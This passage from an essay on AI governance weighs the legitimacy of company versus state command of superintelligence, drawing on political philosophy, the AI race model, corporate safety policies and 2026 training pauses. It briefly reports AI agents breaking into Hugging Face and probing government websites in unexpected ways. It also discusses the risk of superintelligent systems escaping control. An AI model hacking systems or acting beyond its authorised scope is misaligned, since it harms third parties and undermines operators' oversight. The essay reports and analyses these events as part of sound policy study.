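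### The customers Anthropic turned away

Companies also restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic never offered Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by entities in China or another unsupported country. It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance China's military or to train competing models. In February 2026 Amodei said cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

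The cost of the decision makes it hard to dismiss as commercial. Amodei presented it as a way to protect America's lead in AI, which is a national aim, though he also believes the whole world would be worse off if autocracies led. He may be right. A person in Chengdu could be better off in the long run if the Chinese army doesn't have Claude, even though she can't use it either. So a company can consistently claim to serve people it won't accept as customers.

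American officials who restrict exports of AI chips to China also say that a democratic lead is good for the world. Neither Anthropic nor the US government asked the people of China, about a sixth of humanity, what they thought. Restrictions on access don't always follow national borders, since Anthropic had earlier kept Claude Mythos Preview from nearly everyone, including Americans.

### DeepMind and its owner

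A company's global aims can also fail because its owner has other plans. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. At one stage they hoped to turn it into a "global interest company", which would serve humanity and not only Google's shareholders. According to the technology news site Fudzilla, co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff on a video call in 2021 that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

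The laboratory has since become Google DeepMind, the centre of Google's AI business. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Staff told Fortune (2026) that they felt steady pressure for things to move to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied that power was shifting there and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

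It isn't clear how much the founders' plan would have changed. An independent DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, and it would have been subject to British law. The founders cared enough about a global mission to negotiate for years, and they had skills that Google badly wanted, but they still failed. This suggests that founders need to settle who can overrule their company's mission before they sell the company.

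### Counting heads

Forethought offers a rough way to compare commanders by how many people they represent. Moving from a single ruler to a system that represents 100 million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, meaning eight successive multiplications by ten. Going on from 100 million to all 8 billion people multiplies the number by only 80, which adds about 1.9 more. (Forethought starts the last step from "hundreds of millions" and calls it one order of magnitude.)

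| People with a say | Number | Orders of magnitude above one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 |
| A company board | 10 | 1 |
| A medium-sized democracy | 100 million | 8 |
| The United States | about 340 million | 8.5 |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 9.9 |

A ten-person board that answers to no one else is therefore much closer to a dictator than to a democracy. Replacing it with the American electorate would increase the number of people with a say by about 7.5 orders of magnitude, and extending the vote from Americans to everyone would add another 1.4. On this scale, the United States' exclusion of most of the world is a very poor reason to give command to a board instead.

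Bostrom's figures seemed to favour the company, since he objected that a national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. The two calculations disagree partly because Bostrom has in mind a company with shareholders all over the world, while the table is for a company with a closed board. They also measure different things. Forethought measures moral diversity, the range of values that can influence a decision. Orders of magnitude make sense for that, because the second person in a room usually adds more to the discussion than the millionth. They make much less sense for medicine or income. If a superintelligence cured cancer and only Americans got the cure, more than seven and a half billion people would go without, but the loss would be only 1.4 orders of magnitude on this scale.

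The number of people making the decisions is a crude measure even of their diversity. Ten people from ten countries might disagree about more things than a thousand engineers from San Francisco would. In a democracy, a president or a small committee might give the orders, but citizens count as represented because they can vote those people out. A company's board could represent a wide public in the same way if that public elected it, but the representation would then come mostly from the election rather than from the company.

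Forethought points out that most of the beings whose lives are at stake, including future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would go unrepresented even in a global democracy. A thoughtful board might do more for them than an electorate would, but so might a thoughtful dictator, and neither would be obliged to help them.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to giving everyone in the world a vote, because it fears that a global electorate might vote for autocracy. In a survey across 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of military or strongman rule for their own country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project. The coalition would give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Most of the world would then share the gains of superintelligence but have no control over it, which is also roughly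 what OpenAI and Anthropic offer humanity.

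## The objection from democratic legitimacy

A company could share the gains of a superintelligence with everyone while giving outsiders no say in what the system does. Even if most people lived better than they do now, many would still object that nobody had asked them. In November 2025 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026).

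Nobody elects the head of a carmaker either, and in 2025 people who disliked Anthropic's decisions could mostly avoid its products, but nobody could avoid the decisions of a company that commanded a superintelligence. The objection doesn't assume that those decisions would be bad, so the fairest test is to imagine a company that keeps the peace, cures diseases and treats everyone decently, and ask whether anything would still be wrong.

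### Ruling well and having the right to rule

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) separates two judgements that people often make together. Justifying a kind of state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Showing that a particular state is legitimate means showing that it has an exclusive right to impose binding duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to force them if they don't.

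Simmons, a political philosopher, compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, but those qualities don't give it any right to make you its customer. Only its dealings with you can give it the right to bill you. He says the same about benefits nobody asked for. A company that cured cancer would deserve gratitude, and payment from whoever had agreed to buy the cure, but the cure would not give it a right to decide which laboratories in Brazil may stay open.

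Popularity wouldn't give the company that right either. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate if its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination, and that people have often come to believe in the rights of whoever held irresistible power over them. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas win elections after their own news channels shift public opinion. Simmons thinks consent counts only if it is free and informed, and it would be hard to tell whether consent met either condition if the company asking for it controlled the most persuasive system ever built.

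But states also have trouble meeting Simmons's standard. He follows John Locke in holding that the right to rule comes from people's actual consent, and almost nobody has consented to the state they live under. Voting for the losing candidate is not obviously consent to the winner. Immanuel Kant's followers view states more favorably, arguing that people can't have secure rights without one, so everyone has a duty to live under one. Simmons replies that this doesn't explain why anyone must obey the particular state they live in.

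So the distinction between ruling well and having the right to rule doesn't by itself favour a state over a company. To favour a state, the objection needs a standard that some real states could meet and the company would fail.

### Knowing better

The philosopher David Estlund offers one such standard in *Democratic Authority* (2007). The case for rule by the wise, which he calls epistocracy, is that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than others which these are, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that the conclusion follows, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

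Since Estlund doesn't think a government needs everyone's actual consent, he has to explain what else expertise lacks. He argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Some objections carry no weight, such as the complaint of a man who thinks his own race should rule. But a point of view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Estlund says that even if the pope really did know God's will, it wouldn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

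A safety-focused company is in the same position as the pope, because reasonable people doubt that skill at building AI brings political wisdom, and their doubts would remain reasonable even if the company were wise. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund responds to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes by arguing that education may well help people to rule, but educated people may also share biases that cancel the benefit. The same could be true of AI researchers. A critic would only have to show that it is reasonable to suspect them of bias, not prove that they are biased.

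Democracy has to pass this test as well. Estlund defends it because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, not because it is fair, since tossing a coin would be just as fair and much easier. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer should respect even a mistaken verdict, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth and people with very different outlooks can see that they are. Other procedures might be more accurate than democracy, but Estlund thinks it is the most accurate of those that every qualified point of view could accept.

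The economist Bryan Caplan wasn't persuaded. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund told him that "What makes you boss?" was a real question, and that some bosses have a good answer to it. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". An essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians concludes that if some form of epistocracy turns out to perform better than democracy, even with its realistic flaws, people ought to adopt it.

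Estlund's argument would hold even if a company governed perfectly, as long as reasonable people could still dispute that it had, but it would be less secure if nobody could. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that refusing to consent to an authority is sometimes morally wrong, and that the authority then binds people as if they had consented. Refusing a company's authority might be wrong in this way after fifty years of plainly flawless government. *Authority and Expertise* makes the more practical argument that citizens have no reason to obey experts if they can't reliably identify them or would each choose different ones. A long and undeniable record of good government would remove most of that difficulty too.

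Even then, the record would be an odd reason to prefer the company, because an obedient superintelligence would give a state the same advice, and a state that followed it could do equally well. Estlund notes that Aristotle made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would add nothing. A superintelligence might be that wise, but the company's directors would not be, and they would still decide when to take its advice.

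### A kind master

Philip Pettit's argument applies even if the company is wise. Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, takes his view of freedom from the Roman republic. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls the Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The Romans still called the slave unfree because he had a master. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) updates the image with a doorkeeper. All the doors in front of you are open, but he can shut any of them whenever he likes, so you go through only because he lets you.

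Applied to a company with a decisive advantage, the argument runs:

1. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or threatening to do any of these.
2. An agent that can interfere more or less at will dominates the other person, even if it never uses the power.
3. People are unfree if someone dominates them in their basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and associating with others.
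4. A company whose superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage could interfere at will in anyone's basic liberties.
5. Everyone would therefore be unfree under that company, however well it treated them.

Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they aren't completely protected from everybody else. An employee whose boss could sack her for her political opinions fails this "eyeball test", even if the boss never would. Under the company's stewardship, a journalist in Lagos might criticise its directors for years without trouble, but only because they allowed it. Learning to like this arrangement wouldn't make the journalist free, just as a prisoner doesn't become free by coming to enjoy prison.

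Even perfect results would not answer this argument, because the complaint is about the company's power, not how the company uses it. Anyone who rejects the argument must reject one of its premises. Someone who thinks, as Isaiah Berlin did, that freedom is the absence of interference will say that the journalist is already free. That seems too quick, because the journalist has a reason to be cautious that he wouldn't have if the directors had no power over him. He would have that reason even if the directors were perfectly good, since other people will eventually replace them.

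A state also has enormous power over people, and Pettit has to explain how it could avoid being their master. He worries that it might fence its citizens in, treat some of them worse than others, or impose whatever laws it likes. Citizens can limit these powers by upholding elections, a right to leave, and general laws applied by independent courts, and by challenging decisions in court, in the media and in the streets. If all this works, a woman who finds a prison going up near her house can put it down to tough luck instead of the ill will of officials. Pettit only sketches how a state could meet these conditions, and many real states would not. A company in sole command of superintelligence would meet none of them, and nobody could leave a system that covered the planet.

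The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that if the people as a whole were strong enough to control the state, they would become a new master over each individual. Pettit answers that the people are not an agent that can form plans against anyone, and that they can act together only in ways their constitution provides for, such as voting. Kolodny cares more about whether some people stand above others as superiors. As Pettit reads him, powerful people can do a good deal to remove that complaint just by behaving well. A modest and scrupulous company would do better by Kolodny's standard than by Pettit's, which requires limits that the people under the power can enforce.

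Pettit's argument favours a state only while its citizens can still control it, and a superintelligence could free a president from that control. A government that no longer needed soldiers or officials to cooperate could ignore its courts and voters as easily as a company could ignore its customers.

### Decisions that a private body cannot make

In *The Privatized State*, Chiara Cordelli (2020), a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, argues that a government cannot rule legitimately if it hands work such as prisons, welfare and military operations to private bodies on a large scale. Icardi (2024), in a work also titled *The Privatized State*, explains Cordelli's concern that contractors not only deliver services but also make decisions that affect people's liberty, such as who counts as fit for work. Cordelli thinks people are equally free only if institutions that act for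 all of them make those decisions. A private body can act only on its own will, so the people under it depend on somebody else's will, much as they would without a state.

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel go further. In *The Case Against Privatization*, they argue that even a private jailer who does exactly what the state orders isn't carrying out the state's order. Punishment is supposed to express the public's condemnation of a crime, and a firm can't condemn anyone on the public's behalf. Similarly, they argue that mercenaries can fight a war, but not for the public good of a political community. Their *Inherently Public Goods* (2024) concludes that private bodies cannot provide some goods even in principle. A decision is made in the citizens' name only if it reflects their perspectives and they are answerable for it.

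An order to stop every rival AI project, by sabotage if necessary, resembles an act of war. If a mercenary who follows orders exactly can't act on the public's behalf, a company that gives the orders itself is even less able to. Americans could reasonably deny responsibility for what it did. But the argument gives no reason to stop a company from using a superintelligence to design medicines, for example, as long as nobody has to take them.

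The argument is meant to hold even if private control produces perfect results. In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026), Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, asks whether a private system would still be unjust if its results were as good as a public one's, or better. He thinks that neither Cordelli's book nor Dorfman and Harel's shows that it would. He also criticises similar reasoning by Israel's Supreme Court, which struck down a law on private prisons in 2009. The court held that a prison firm's economic motives violated inmates' human rights even if it treated them exactly as a public prison would. Volokh points out that a public guard may care only about his pay, while the people running a private prison may want to do the job well.

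Volokh's main reply is that governments can write public standards into a contract or a statute. American courts, for instance, already give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other prisoners. Another critique, *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, argues that policymaking by public bureaucracies faces much the same problem of legitimacy that Cordelli finds in private firms. Both replies make it doubtful that an institution's legitimacy depends much on whether it is private. But the contractors Volokh defends all work for a government that sets the contract's terms and decides whether to renew it. A company with the final say over a superintelligence would have no such customer, so his defence of private prisons doesn't extend to it.

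Of the three arguments, Pettit's holds up best if the company's results are perfect. Dorfman and Harel's holds up equally well only for someone who already accepts that certain acts must be the public's own.

### How far Altman defers

On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place, Altman answered questions on X. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as a democratically elected government. He said OpenAI would turn its system off if the Pentagon broke the agreed rules, but he also said "We trust their authority" and that OpenAI would not turn it off because it disagreed with a lawful military decision.

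In the same session, Altman wrote that the thought of AI companies acting as though they outranked the government terrified him, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). On 5 March, he told investors at a Morgan Stanley conference that the government "is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", and that it would be bad for society if companies stopped working with it because they disliked who was in charge.

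This deference had limits. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. OpenAI stressed on X that it controls how it trains its models and which requests they refuse, and on LinkedIn that its contract lets it change its safeguards at its own discretion. Altman may well be right about surveillance, but a company that decides for itself which laws are unconstitutional is doing what courts normally do. In practice, OpenAI's position is close to Amodei's.

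Neither man was claiming a right to rule. Simmons says that merely declining to take part in an enterprise isn't attacking it, and a company that refuses to sell something is usually only declining to take part. The objection "Who elected you?" is therefore much stronger against a company that gives orders than against one that refuses a customer. This difference would disappear if the company had a decisive advantage, because everyone would then depend on its decisions about what to withhold.

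### The firm that sells atomic bombs

After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay that uses a story to make the case for the state. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan that could kill huge numbers of people. The president gets a call from Robert Oppenheimer, who in this version of history runs the McBombalds Corporation, a public benefit corporation that sells fast food and weapons. The company has just tested an atomic bomb.

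Truman wants to buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer says the board isn't comfortable with using them on cities. He agrees that the government should take charge of nuclear policy eventually, but for now he offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near any population centre. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal and can disable the kill switch whenever it likes. Oppenheimer assures Truman that he and his fellow executives can be trusted.

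The story works partly because the company's policy is decent. The company offers a demonstration, which is nearly what the Chicago scientists urged in June 1945, and many readers will think that the real Truman should have tried one. They may still find it intolerable that a fast-food company gets to decide. That reaction is hard to explain unless the right to decide matters separately from deciding well.

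But McBombalds both sells bombs with a kill switch and keeps its own arsenal, and the arsenal is far more alarming. If it sold the restricted bombs and kept none, Truman would have a frustrating supplier, and he could look for another or build his own bombs. With a private arsenal that the government can't match, McBombalds becomes a power above the government. Anthropic in early 2026 was much closer to the frustrating supplier, since the Pentagon soon had other models to use, but a company commanding a superintelligence would be like McBombalds with its arsenal.

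The essay also considers the decision only from the American side. The people of Hiroshima had elected neither Truman nor McBombalds, and they would surely have preferred the bomb with the kill switch. Truman's mandate was weaker than the story suggests, because Americans had elected him as vice president and hardly any of them knew the bomb existed. His office gave him a claim to decide for Americans, but it is much less clear what right he had over people in Japan. Any such right came from the laws of war, not from an election.

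a16z grants that the answer to its puzzle isn't obvious, and that no law of the universe makes the American government the most responsible steward. It asks critics to say who else deserves the power, and concludes that "America is all we have" until they do. The demand is reasonable, and supporters of the company have to meet it. The conclusion works only as a default, though, and it would sound different to a reader in Canada or Japan.

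### Whose government?

When Altman said that the government should be more powerful than companies, Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* pointed out that OpenAI operates in all but seven countries. It operates in Canada, for example, which President Trump has threatened to annex. Canadian officials had recently questioned OpenAI because it failed to warn the authorities about a user its systems had flagged, who later carried out a mass shooting. OpenAI promised new protocols, but another government might find them too strict or too lax. Gizmodo thinks Altman meant Trump, to whom OpenAI executives have given millions of dollars, and that Altman's principle may not outlast Trump's presidency.

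The principle could be right even if Altman holds it for convenience. The difficulty about borders is more serious. Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that a state exists to serve all of its people and so "has legitimacy that a company as we currently think of it cannot". Wroe is writing for Australians, who have no vote in the United States. If an American president commanded a superintelligence, its orders could bind Australians as firmly as Americans, and Wroe's argument would not give the president the right to bind them.

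Defenders of the company can therefore say, largely correctly, that it and the American government are equally illegitimate for about 96% of the world's population. Simmons treats legitimacy as a relation between a state and each person under it, so a state can have a right to rule some people and not others. Estlund's and Pettit's standards also imply that the American government lacks legitimacy for Australians, because an American election is not an accepted procedure for ruling them and gives them no control over that government.

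Even if the United States has no more claim than a company to rule people abroad, it has some claim to rule its own 340 million people, while the company has no claim to rule anyone. An elected government could also use a superintelligence mainly at home and seek other countries' agreement before doing anything that bound them. The problem of borders is therefore a good argument for some shared arrangement among states, like the group of elected governments that Amodei has proposed, but a poor argument for leaving command with Anthropic.

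Many states aren't democratic, and the objection has little force when a company is compared with one of them. A dictator has no better claim to have been elected than Amodei does, and by Pettit's standard, the subjects of an autocracy already have a master. If the only choice were between a careful company and an autocracy, it would depend on which was likely to rule better, because legitimacy would hardly favor either. The company's disadvantage would also shrink if the alternative were a democracy whose leader had escaped the control of courts and voters.

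### Borrowing a mandate

A company could ask an elected legislature to put it in command of superintelligence. Legislatures often delegate power to central banks, licensing boards and private standards bodies, and a company that Congress had chosen could at least show that elected representatives had authorized it. Cordelli would object that private bodies can't receive this kind of power. Volokh would presumably say that legitimacy depends on the statute. On his approach, a law that set the company's purposes, gave people rights against it and held it to the standards that bind public agencies might be enough.

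A legislature can't delegate a right it doesn't have. The British Parliament repeatedly renewed the East India Company's charter before taking control of India away from it in 1858. The renewals may have given the company a mandate from Britain, but the Indians it ruled had no part in them. An Act of Congress putting a company in charge of superintelligence would leave most of the world in a similar position.

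Parliament could also take back the powers it had delegated, which is a large part of why the arrangement was delegation rather than surrender. If the company's superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage, however, Congress's repeal of the law would take effect only if the company accepted it.

### Asking the public

Companies have tried consulting the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules they would give an AI system. Participants used an online platform to vote on short statements about how the system should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers looked for statements that were popular across groups with different opinions and left out divisive ones, such as those on whether the common good should come before individual rights.

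Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic trained a small version of Claude on the new constitution, and it was roughly as capable as a model trained on the staff's version and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one of the new principles, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its main models.

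None of this bound Anthropic, which chose the question, the country and the method, turned the answers into rules, and decided which of them to keep. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said it did not intend the results to be binding for the time being. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries about its models' behaviour, adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, and declined others.

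A company that runs these exercises will probably make better rules. By Estlund's standard, the exercises could become part of an acceptable procedure if their results had authority. By Pettit's standard, they change nothing so far, because a master who asks his slaves for advice and often takes it is still their master. But if an assembly of people chosen at random from many countries could veto the company's orders, and the company couldn't dissolve it, the company would no longer have the final say.

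Polling shows little public confidence in either the government or companies on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The three-point gap means little, because regulating AI and developing it are different tasks.

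The American government's position is weaker outside the United States. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the US, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country to do it, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These questions were about regulating ordinary AI, and people might answer very differently if asked who should command a superintelligence.

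## The objection from commercial incentives

Even a company that the public had chosen to command a superintelligence would have to cover its expenses, and the objection is that this would change the orders its directors give. They might put a system to work too early, skip an expensive safeguard, or use the system for whatever sells. Supporters answer that a safety-focused company has put its purpose above profit, and that a company with a superintelligence would soon have all the money it could want. The second answer may be correct, but it doesn't apply to the years when the company is still trying to build one.

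### How money could change an order

Suppose the directors of a leading AI company want to spend six months checking a new system before they use it. In the meantime they have to pay for data centres, which cost more than customers currently bring in. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). But *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) reports that revenue at the big AI companies isn't keeping pace with spending. If lenders and investors lose patience during the six months, the company may lose the computers it needs for the checks.

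Investors also expect a return. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a record initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares sold for $83 each in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). People who pay that much are mostly paying for profits Anthropic hasn't made yet. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may lawfully disappoint these investors. The listing also helps the mission a little, because holders of $2 million in shares can now sue if the directors neglect it. But a company whose share price collapses will find it harder to raise money again.

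Staff own shares too. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. OpenAI's current and former staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Google's engineers got their company out of Project Maven in 2018 by objecting, and an engineer who objects to a launch today may be cutting the value of her own savings and those of everyone at the next desk. (Once she has sold some shares, she can also better afford to resign.)

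The remaining pressure comes from competitors, who may release their own systems during the six months. Even directors who did not care about money would feel this pressure, because they would be giving the lead to people they consider less careful.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition could lead careful people to take terrible risks. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

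The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount gains a better chance of winning, which matters more if µ is small or enmity is high. It pays with a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of them. The gain and the cost balance at

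s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if that fraction comes to 1 or more.

If two bitter rivals (µ = 1, e = 1) are both completely safe, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. So it cuts, and its rival cuts in response. They stop at s = 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its own safety level. Each still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

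The same formula gives the chance of disaster for other races with µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by being reckless. Knowledge can make it worse as well. If the two bitter rivals each know their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. (In that version extra teams can sometimes make things safer, when capability matters much more than corner-cutting, since a weak team is then less likely to win.)

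These percentages aren't forecasts. The model is also somewhat less persuasive if the superintelligence is obedient, because the disaster people usually have in mind is a system escaping control. But a team in a hurry can also do too little to protect the system from theft, or to work out what an order will do before giving it.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include money, so a team in it could also be a government, and they mention trust between nations as one way to lower enmity. Governments might well race harder than companies. OpenAI could survive Google building superintelligence first, but a government may see a rival's superintelligence as the end of its country's independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seemed worse.

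Nationalization might still help by merging a country's companies into one team. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two states with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance. But if the companies' enmity were only 0.3, their risk would be 33%, and replacing them with the two hostile states would raise it to 50%. Whether nationalization reduces the risk therefore depends largely on how much AI companies mind losing to each other, which nobody has measured.

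Some researchers doubt that states are trapped in this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. Consistent with this, players in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to what their opponent had just done, and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. If real laboratories behave like this, the most dangerous one will be whichever is about to lose, whether a company or a government runs it.

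### Promises that changed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that no investor could demand a return. By 2019 donations could not pay for the computers it wanted. It set up a subsidiary whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In December 2024, a year after the nonprofit's board removed and then reinstated Altman, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. Former employees objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, and in May 2025 the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

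OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation and removing the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if the restructuring didn't happen by the end of the year.

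OpenAI's removal of its profit cap is a very clear case of money changing a company's structure. In 2023 OpenAI described the cap as its protection against the temptation to chase unlimited value, but two years later it gave up the cap to raise capital. The nonprofit still controls the company on paper, though it might have lost that control if two state governments hadn't intervened.

Anthropic has also changed its main safety promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, as a commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that contains no such general promise.

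Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had done little about safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. That could be true, but a team in the race model would say the same thing while cutting its safety to match its rivals. OpenAI had allowed for a similar move in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

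Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and the company had revised it several times before. People who joined because of the commitment to pause could still fairly say they had understood it as a promise.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay depends on its competitors. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. If its rivals all have strong safeguards, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding those safeguards, and to delaying until it can. In other circumstances, it says it would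 strongly consider a pause.

The promise about having a lead matters most for the question of command, because a company with a decisive advantage would have a very large lead. The promise would then apply when the company was most powerful, which is when people would most want it to. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, the promise lapses once it thinks it has lost its lead, and its board can rewrite the policy.

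### Money they gave up

Both companies have also turned down revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than anything it had sold before. The company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June it put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale with more safeguards. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of sales, at a time when a competitor might have caught up. It got some benefit in return, because withholding a model as too powerful to sell is effective advertising.

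In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that tests had suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

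The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business, which makes the decision more impressive. Between the first and second quarters, revenue had grown 18% to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that the company wasn't catching up with Anthropic. Sceptics pointed out, however, that nobody outside OpenAI can tell a pause for safety from a training run that has gone badly, and that a company whose agents have just attacked another business has selfish reasons to be careful. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI later paused training a second time, after agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

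Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer. More surprisingly, Amodei announced on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

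In June, when Anthropic first talked about a worldwide slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The November pause is fairly good evidence against that, because new shareholders had just paid for growth and nothing in the company's policy obliged it to stop. But a pause in releases is easier to accept than a pause in research, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using its best models while customers go without them.

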